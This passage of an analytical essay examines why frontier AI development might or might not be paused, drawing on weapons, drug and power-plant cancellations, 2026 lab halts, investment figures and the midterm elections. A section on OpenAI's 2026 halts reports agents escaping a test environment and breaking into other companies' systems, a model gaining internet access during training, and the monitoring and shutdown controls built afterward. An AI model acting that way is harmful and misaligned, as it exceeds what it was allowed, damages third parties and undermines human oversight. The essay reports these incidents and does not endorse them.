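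A state that pauses also risks falling behind a rival that secretly restarts. Suppose A and B both pause, B secretly starts rebuilding its program, and A finds out *d* months later and starts rebuilding too. If A needs *a* months to rebuild and B needs *b* months, A will resume work *d* + *a* − *b* months after B. If *d* is three months and both sides need two months to rebuild, A falls three months behind. If A has dispersed its team and needs 12 months while B still needs only two, A falls 13 months behind. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its own team and to want the other's broken up.

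If both sides disperse their teams and need 12 months to rebuild them, A is again only three months behind. But it discovers the cheating nine months before B can resume serious work, which leaves time to protest or negotiate. Equal dispersal can therefore make an agreement safer, as long as inspectors can see a program being rebuilt. It also makes the agreement more expensive for both sides, and each has to trust that the other has let its specialists go. That trust can be badly misplaced, since the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

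A pause in training frontier AI models could easily leave the teams in place, as Anthropic's six-week delay did. Companies could also store a partly trained model and resume training it later, which nobody can do with a half-finished production line. Such a pause would be relatively cheap, but companies could restart quickly afterward. Some opponents argue that a pause would end all investment in AI, in which case many teams would break up even if no rule required it.

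## How companies stop costly projects, and what AI developers have stopped

Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so research on how companies give up expensive projects is at least as relevant as the record of weapons programs. Drug development is useful to study because every drug passes through the same stages, which lets researchers see which companies stopped and when.

### Drug companies with one product

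In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Some belonged to large companies with many products, and others to early-stage companies that had never brought a drug to market and often had only one promising candidate. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients at much greater cost.

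The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. They seem to have continued with drugs that a larger company would have dropped. Better drugs wouldn't explain the pattern, because they should have produced better results too.

Suppose the next trial costs $40 million and has a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $300 million. The expected return is $30 million, so shareholders do better if the company stops. If the company has no other drug, its manager may lose their job by stopping, while a trial keeps the company open for a few more years. A manager at a large company could spend the same $40 million on an equally valuable drug with a 20% chance of success, for an expected return of $60 million, and would still have a job.

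Early-stage companies with large cash reserves showed the pattern most strongly. A company short of money has to persuade investors to fund each new trial, and they can refuse. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the pattern to a conflict of interest between managers and shareholders. But founders who sincerely believe in their only drug would behave in much the same way, and cash would let them do so for longer.

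OpenAI and Anthropic have no other large business, so they resemble the one-drug companies when deciding whether to give up frontier AI altogether. Google would still have its search engine and advertising. But all three companies run many models and research projects, so each is more like the large drug company when deciding whether to stop a single training run. This alone suggests that AI developers would stop particular runs fairly readily but resist a complete halt.

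### New managers and bad loans

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment suggested that people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. He later looked for the same effect in banks. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. The new managers had less reason to insist that a borrower would eventually repay.

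This field evidence is valuable because attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. However, a new manager may also write off loans early to blame the losses on the previous manager and make later profits look better. Pressure from regulators could also lead a bank to replace its managers and write off bad loans at about the same time. And a write-off only records a loss, so the bank may have stopped lending to that customer long before.

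### Shoreham and the power of creditors

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) decided to build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, for about $75 million. It gave up in 1989 after spending more than $5 billion, and the plant never operated commercially. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied the case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993).

Ross and Staw argue that LILCO's reasons for continuing to build the plant changed. At first, the forecasts supported building it because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power looked cheap. Later, managers wanted to defend their own judgement. By the 1980s, the plant accounted for so much of LILCO's assets that writing it off could have bankrupted the company.

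Local opposition then made it doubtful that the plant would ever open. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that no plan could protect its residents, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO appointed a new chairman in 1984, but this did not stop the project, and the company went on seeking a license for another five years.

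LILCO finally gave up the Shoreham plant because a settlement in 1989 made abandoning it less costly. A utility can normally charge its customers for a working plant, but its shareholders may have to absorb the cost of an abandoned one. Under the settlement, LILCO handed Shoreham to a state authority for one dollar, and the state allowed a series of rate increases that kept the company solvent. Most of the money was already lost, and the settlement put much of that loss on customers.

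LILCO's debts made it harder for the company to abandon the plant, because it would have had to repay them without any income from the plant. But creditors can also force a halt. In the same period, the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency owned by local utilities, was building five reactors, whose estimated cost had reached about $24 billion by 1981. Its managing director, Robert Ferguson, who had taken over the year before, recommended stopping work on two of them. The agency cancelled both in January 1982 after failing to arrange financing, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

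The difference was probably how much money each project still had to raise. Lenders have the most power over a project that needs large new loans, as the two Washington reactors did, and much less over one that is nearly finished. Frontier AI developers are closer to the position of the Washington reactors, since each generation of models has needed a larger round of funding than the last.

### Apple's car and General Motors' Cruise

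Apple spent about ten years developing an electric car that it never announced. In February 2024 it told nearly 2,000 employees that the project was over, according to Bloomberg, and moved many of them to generative AI. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion. That averages about $1 billion a year, or roughly 1% of Apple's 2023 profit. Apple gave no public explanation, but press reports described repeated changes to how autonomous the car would be and doubts about its profit margin.

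General Motors bought Cruise, a developer of driverless taxis, in 2016 and put more than $10 billion into it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had already carried paying passengers, so this was a truncation. General Motors kept some of the engineers to work on driver assistance, and in 2025 it announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

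Tim Cook at Apple and Mary Barra at General Motors were in charge both when their companies took on these projects and when they stopped them. Both companies had profitable businesses to return to and other work for the engineers, which fits Guedj and Scharfstein's results better than Staw's.

But Apple had no car to sell, and Cruise had fallen behind Waymo, so neither gave up a lead. These cases suggest that a large company will abandon a project after spending $10 billion on it if the company is losing, but they are much weaker evidence about a company that is winning. Apple also moved some of its car engineers to AI, and it isn't obvious what similar alternative investors in AI would have.

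### OpenAI's halts in July and August 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported at the end of the month that chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. On August 18, the company announced a second, separate pause of two weeks.

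OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August 18 announcement, describes these as separate measures. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what could resume.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

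OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause, so it may have overlapped with the earlier stop, and Altman could have been referring to either. The company had a second reason for caution, evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, but it reached that conclusion only on August 7. If the two weeks were over by August 18, they had begun by August 4, which suggests that the July incident was the more immediate cause.

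Two other restrictions were still in force on August 18. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many tasks involving Astra were also waiting to be moved to more secure systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) had reported on August 10 that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" with a new model.

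OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the inference computing it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Anthropic later postponed its next training run, however.

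Axios described a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies said that competition prevented any one developer from slowing down alone. OpenAI delayed some of its work by a few weeks that summer, so the claim is too strong if it covers such short, partial delays.

### The pause from September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, and the company stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as also pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more testing.

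Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI met those conditions. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI held its developer conference on September 29, during the pause, so stopping its most advanced research did not stop the rest of the company's work.

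OpenAI set the conditions and decided when it had met them. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that they had not verified this. Self-assessment may be enough for a company's own pause, but a rival deciding whether to pause as well would want better evidence.

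Stopping the run took about two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software noticed the behavior within 15 minutes and that a person began checking it three minutes later. Under the August procedures, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's central control system, which can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works at the level of the computers running the model, so it does not rely on researchers to build a stop function into their own programs. If the system fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. A company with such a system could hardly argue that it was technically unable to stop, though cutting off a model's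 output is far easier than giving up the project.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

That summer, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so on June 12 using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing system for AI models, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

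This case is evidence that governments can constrain heavily funded companies. An executive agency removed a leading developer's best products using powers it already had. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days and targeted finished models. To stop the training of new models, a government would have to find out about work that customers never see.

| What stopped | When | Who decided | What happened next |
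|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | June 12 to July 1 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic restored both |
| OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July | OpenAI | Work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of August 18 | OpenAI | OpenAI ran smaller tests first |
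| Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training resumed without internet access |

### Why a short halt is easier than a long one

OpenAI's pauses, like Anthropic's six-week delay, resembled a factory closing for repairs. OpenAI had strong business reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, and everyone involved expected the work to resume. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

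A year's halt would cost a company more than 26 times as much as a two-week halt. Suppose a company earns $3 billion a month from its existing models. It can go three months without a new one before customers notice, and after that it loses 10% of its remaining revenue to rivals every month. It would lose no customers in a two-week halt. After a year, nine months of losses would have reduced its revenue to 39% of the original level (0.9⁹), or about $1.2 billion a month. It would still have to pay for data centers it had ordered in expectation of rapid growth.

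The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Early in a halt, a company can support itself with revenue from the models it has already built, and its investors have little reason to leave. None of the 2026 halts lasted long enough to show what investors and lenders would do once they began to doubt that work would resume. None began with a loss of funding either, unlike the cancellation of the two Washington reactors.

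The calculation also depends on rivals continuing. If they had to stop too, the company in the example would keep its customers, but it would still have to pay for the data centers.

### What companies have promised to stop

Several developers have written down in advance when they would hold back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies included capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the highest level, "Critical", needs safeguards even while still in development. In August, OpenAI acted on such a policy by restricting Astra, even though doing so hurt the company.

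These policies leave the decision with the company. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group advises on safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building human-level AI first, but it has never acted on that promise.

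Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now accepts an obligation to delay mainly when it is ahead of other developers and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

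That condition makes commercial sense, because the leader can wait without falling behind. It also means the promise is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. The six-week training delay is consistent with the new policy, since Anthropic was in the lead at the time. The 2026 revision also shows that a company can withdraw a promise to stop before having to keep it.

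OpenAI is also concerned about stopping alone. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued for rules that would also apply to its rivals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then stop unless somebody could justify continuing it, which would reverse the usual burden of proof. The rule's effect would depend on who judged the evidence, and OpenAI currently judges its own.

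## The money, voters and agencies behind frontier AI

The halts of 2026 ended before they could cost investors much, and no legislature had to vote on them. A halt of a year or more would probably cost investors a lot and require a legislative vote, so its chances would depend on investors and lenders, on voters, and on the officials who want to use the models.

### Where the money comes from

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, pay for a large part of the data centers behind frontier AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital spending (money spent on buildings and equipment) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and more in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with frontier AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion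 last quarter, for example, went outside its cloud business.

So far the four companies have paid for most of this from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $151 billion a quarter earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. Another fall as large as the last quarter's would make it negative. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter.

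*No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) puts the total borrowings of the same four companies and Oracle at about $430 billion. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending to date at more than $2 trillion. Even if all the borrowing had gone into buildings and equipment, it would have paid for only about a fifth of that spending. These figures exclude the AI developers themselves and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rely more on outside money.

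The shift toward borrowing could make a halt easier or harder. Lenders helped end two of the Washington reactors by refusing new loans, and they could do the same to data centers if they lost confidence. But they would also lose money if a government stopped the work, so they have a growing reason to oppose a legally imposed halt.

### Sunk, committed and recoverable money

The largest sums are ones companies have promised but not yet paid. 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of nine technology companies' filings from August 2026. The companies had about $1.2 trillion in leases that had not begun and $1.9 trillion in purchase commitments, mostly for AI. Together these exceed the estimated $2.4 trillion cost of all 104 weapons programs in GAO's latest assessment.

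Accounting rules keep such promises off a company's balance sheet until the lease starts or the goods arrive. The newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of them at five companies, eight times as much as about four years earlier, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. Leung objects to calling this hidden debt, since the companies disclosed it and some payments are up to 30 years away, but stresses that a company can't drop these contracts like an ordinary spending plan. The five-company total rose to $2.14 trillion when Alphabet, Google's parent, filed its next results.

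| Money | Amount | Status | If the training of new frontier models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past capital spending, four companies | Over $2 trillion | Sunk, apart from what the equipment can still earn or sell for | Data centers could run existing models |
| Capital spending still planned for 2026, four companies | $205–225 billion in late October | Unspent, but partly under contract | Companies could cut some of it |
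| Purchase commitments, nine companies | $1.9 trillion | Committed | Suppliers could demand payment |
| Leases not yet begun, nine companies | $1.2 trillion | Committed | Landlords could demand rent |
| Income from future models | Unknown | Expected | Investors would lose much of it |

How much of this money companies can recover depends on how many of them stop. If one developer gave up training, it could rent its chips to a rival, and its suppliers could find other buyers. But if every developer had to stop, they would all try to sell or rent out spare computing power at once, and the price would fall. A wider halt therefore lowers the resale value and raises the exit cost in the decision rule for sunk costs. A ban on training wouldn't make it illegal to buy chips or rent a building, so companies might still have to honor many of their contracts.

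Some contracts spread the losses further. Meta agreed to rent Hyperion, a huge data center under construction in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. It also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it left early. According to 董, Meta recorded no liability for this promise because it considered payment unlikely. That may be fair for one building in normal times, but a long halt could lead many tenants to leave at once. Chipmakers including Nvidia and Broadcom have backed some of their customers' financing with similar guarantees, which Bloomberg put at about $70 billion in total.

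The money already committed therefore creates stronger pressure to continue than in most of the weapons cases, and that pressure is growing quickly. The main difference is that taxpayers pay the contractor's termination costs when the Pentagon cancels a weapon, whereas the losses from a government ban on frontier training would fall first on shareholders and lenders. They would then ask the government to compensate them.

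### What data centers could earn without new models

Even without new models, a data center's owner could recover much of its cost. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will last six years. Its owner expects to clear $3 billion a year by running ever better models, for a total of $18 billion. If training stopped and the owner cleared only $1.5 billion a year, the total would be $9 billion. The owner would lose $1 billion instead of making $8 billion.

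Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects big cloud companies to do better than that if progress slows. He predicts in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that they would stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Revenue could keep rising while capital spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Luria was describing a slowdown, in which demand keeps growing, but in a complete halt demand might level off once customers had found most of the uses for existing models.

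The developers are in a weaker position. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. That income came from existing models, so a halt in training would not end it. But it is only about a seventh of what the four large companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment this year. The comparison is rough because the cloud companies have other customers, but investors are clearly counting on a great deal of growth.

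Some of that growth depends on models that nobody has trained yet. Meta told investors that its Muse AI is expensive to run, and that the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That improvement is supposed to make Muse profitable. Engineers often make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one to do the same work, so a strict ban on training could keep Muse unprofitable. A ban on training only more capable models would do less damage.

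The equipment also loses value fairly quickly. Google told investors that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centers, with lives of 7 to 40 years. A one-year pause would use up about a sixth of a new server's expected life. But a six-year life also means that most of today's chips will need replacing in the early 2030s, with or without a halt. By then, the money already spent on them will be a much weaker argument for continuing, unless companies have kept spending.

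### How investors reacted to the idea of a slowdown

More people's savings depend on AI than ever depended on any single weapons program, so falling share prices would affect far more people than the owners of a few contractors. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. If they fell by 30%, American wealth would fall by about 10%.

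On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his call to pace AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. On Monday, the next trading day, Nvidia fell 3.4%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*).

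Even that small fall had other possible causes. Oil cost more than $105 a barrel, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) adds that Altman had just confirmed that OpenAI would not go public until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of the pace of development.

Companies that sell equipment did worse than companies that buy it. Roytburg reports that an index of chipmakers was down almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2%. This fits Luria's view that big cloud companies could profit from spending less, so the industry might not oppose a slowdown as a single group. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought spending would continue anyway, because Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They could not do this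 under a halt that bound all the developers.

Investors reacted far more strongly to the November 3 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters elected several governors who wanted to restrict data centers.

| Trading day | What had happened | S&P 500 | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | AI executives had called for a slowdown | −0.5% | −3.4% |
| November 4 | Democrats had won the midterms the day before | +1.6% | −3% |
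| November 5 | Fear of limits on data centers had spread | −4.4% | Nearly −9% during the day |

The fall on November 5 erased about $3 trillion of market value, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Weak earnings at some chip companies and falling markets in Asia contributed. But the companies that depend most directly on data center construction had already fallen on November 4, while the rest of the market was rising. The power company Vistra dropped 14% that day, and Vertiv, which makes electrical and cooling equipment, dropped 13%.

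The reactions probably differed partly because investors believed a state government could stop construction but did not believe companies would stop themselves. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps Amodei proposed, none of which would have required anyone to build fewer data centers. Luria pointed out that no developer had announced an actual moratorium on training.

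Opponents of a halt see November 5 as a warning of what a serious proposal could do to people's savings in a single day. It is less clear how long the damage would last. By November 11 the S&P 500 had almost recovered (Associated Press, *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound*, 2026). The market then fell again, and on November 23 it was still $5 trillion below its peak despite having had its best day since April 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026). AI stocks were still making up their losses on December 1 (Choe, *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, 2026).

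Households have much more wealth tied to AI than to any weapons program, but that wealth rises and falls with share prices. If investors lose faith in AI for ordinary business reasons, a halt would destroy less wealth, and fewer people would have a reason to oppose it. Similarly, most cancellations of weapons programs came when money was already short.

### Few permanent jobs

Members of Congress protected the V-22 and Sentinel largely because the programs employed their voters. Data centers employ many people during construction but few afterward. When Meta announced Hyperion in 2024 as a $10 billion project, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs, or up to $20 million of investment per permanent job.

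By comparison, Rockwell needed 27,000 workers to build the revived B-1 bomber, a program that cost $20.5 billion in 1981. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than $3 million per worker. The comparison is crude, since the bomber jobs disappeared when production ended, while a data center may run for decades. But a legislator defending a program for its local jobs would have a much stronger case with the bomber.

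Data centers bring other local benefits, including investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But states often give up other taxes to attract them. In Texas, the cost of one sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented the exemption while officials were closing their schools for lack of money.

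In a large weapons program, a few places usually gain a lot and everyone else pays a little. The gains from a data center instead go mostly to shareholders and customers around the world, while the people next door get the noise, the demand for water and the pressure on the electricity grid. Frontier AI therefore has much weaker local support than a weapons plant, and in many places it now faces local opposition.

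### Money in politics

AI companies and investors have tried to make up for this with political spending. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Sentinel's main contractor, by contrast, gave members of the Senate ICBM Coalition $1.2 million over eight years. The sums are not directly comparable, because the committees buy their own advertising and can spend on races anywhere in the country, but the AI industry has far more money available.

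AI companies do not all want the same policies, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Weapons contractors, by contrast, rarely fund candidates who criticize the weapons they build. But Anthropic wants regulation, not an indefinite halt, so a proposal for a long halt could unite the industry in opposition.

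### The midterm elections

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. Several towns there banned data centers outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

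A measure usually gets onto a local ballot because opponents have organized, so these 41 places are not typical. But in a national NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76% of voters also said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In Ohio, 71% favored a temporary ban on building new ones, according to Trapnell.

The state results could affect AI development more than the local ones. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new data centers. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of construction, although he had ordered a halt to data center permits in September.

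Members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. This is weak evidence that they lost because of their support, since Republicans were on average more favorable to data centers than Democrats and did badly for many reasons. A fairer test would compare supporters and opponents within the same party.

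State moratoriums on construction would not halt frontier AI. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies could build in other states or abroad. Two of the largest Texas sites, including one meant mostly for Anthropic, are already under construction, so a rule about new projects might not affect them. Hinojosa's moratorium would end once the legislature passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which concern what AI models can do. Scarcity could help companies that already own data centers, since they could charge more for access. But a shortage of computing power would slow the growth of training runs, even without a decision to limit them.

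### Did voters ask for a pause?

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the computer scientist David Krueger (2026) argues that the voters wanted more than that and were asking for a pause on AI development itself. He cites September polls by The Wall Street Journal and Politico as showing that Americans of all political views favor one. He also reports that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. Krueger founded a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers and has co-written a proposal for a pause, so he has a reason to read the election this way.

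The polls are good evidence that a pause is popular, but the election is a different kind of evidence because the ballot measures were about buildings and zoning. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes voters' concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. A person with those concerns might be content if the company built the data center 500 miles away and trained the same model there. Mansoor also found anger at the power of technology companies, which is closer to Krueger's account but isn't a demand to stop training.

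AI was not the main issue in the election either. In the AP's survey of voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey before the election, the cost of living also ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026), and NBC's exit polls showed much the same (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

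Krueger could reply that an issue can matter to voters without being their top concern. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so it is unclear how many voters were thinking about AI models and how many about their electricity bills. Some of the people who named the economy may also have had data centers in mind, since high bills are part of the cost of living.

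CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a data center in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republicans. The issue did not outweigh their party loyalty, so politicians have less to fear from ignoring it. But Republican voters' opposition also means that a restriction could win support from both parties. Krueger notes that Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican, called for a moratorium on data centers and won re-election. The halt to the B-1, which only one party supported, lasted until the other party won the White House.

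The midterms therefore show that opposing the industry's plans can be a winning position, as opposing the supersonic transport was in 1970, but not that voters chose a pause on AI. Some politicians already want to restrict more than data centers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants "a pause on advanced AI development" at the top of her party's agenda, according to Krueger.

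Polls on a pause also seldom ask people what they would give up for one. Public opposition to AI is growing, but nobody has yet tested whether it would hold if people faced all the losses a halt would bring. Support for a pause might fall if its opponents could point to a day like November 5 and to shrinking retirement accounts, or rise after another serious AI accident.

### More than a billion users

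More than a billion people use AI, many of them at work, and they would be a powerful constituency against any rule that took it away.

A halt in training would take nothing away from users at first. They would keep the models they have and go without improvements they haven't yet seen, which people tend to resent less than a loss. Users would have more to complain about as the halt went on, for example if companies could no longer fix a model's weaknesses or if foreign models became better. Many users also live outside the United States and can't vote there.

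Using AI doesn't make someone a supporter of the industry. So many people use AI, and so many oppose data centers, that some must do both. Users' growing dependence on AI is a stronger force than anything comparable in the weapons cases, but it protects existing models much more than the development of new ones.

### What the agencies want

The military, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department all have reasons to want better models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a set of models for national security agencies and said the agencies were already using them for work such as intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

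These contracts are tiny next to the companies' other income, so the developers can do without the Pentagon's money, and the Pentagon can change suppliers. The "iron triangle" of military, contractors and legislators is therefore weak. A weapons contractor, by contrast, may depend on the Pentagon for most of its sales, and the Pentagon may have nowhere else to buy the weapon.

The US government's treatment of Anthropic shows that it feels little obligation to protect a particular developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In November 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, although another court had found a parallel one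 unconstitutional. The Pentagon evidently wanted models it could use as it liked and was willing to harm a leading developer to get them.

The Commerce Department both promotes American industry and enforces export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, in a deal that the commerce secretary helped to negotiate. Intel is not a frontier developer, but its shares fell by more than 5% on the morning after the September slowdown calls. As long as the government keeps its stake, a halt that reduced demand for chips would cost it money directly.

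Agencies could therefore accept the end of any one developer, as the Air Force could accept a different bomber, but they would be much less willing to accept an end to AI progress while they expected China to continue. Choe reported that in September President Trump played down the need to restrain AI for the same reason, saying he worried about losing the country's lead over China. After the midterms, he also defended the expansion of data centers.

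Bureaucratic momentum behind frontier AI is probably weaker today than it was behind the Manhattan Project or the nuclear-powered aircraft, because no large agency exists mainly to build frontier models. This momentum is likely to grow as officials make the models part of their daily work. If training halted, officials could keep the models they already use but would not get the better ones they are planning for.

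A halt could also give some agencies more work. Enforcing it would require inspecting data centers, tracking chips and watching for secret training in other countries, and the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies already do related work. An agency that gained staff and a budget from enforcement would have a reason to defend the halt. But Congress would first have to give an agency that job, probably over the objections of officials who want the next model.

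## Proposals to pause or ban frontier AI, and the obstacles each would meet

Proposals in 2025 and 2026 to restrain frontier AI ranged from letting inspectors into a company to outlawing large training runs worldwide. Inspections would cost investors little. A ban on the next generation of models would face opposition from investors and from agencies that want those models, and it would need the cooperation of rival states.

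### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

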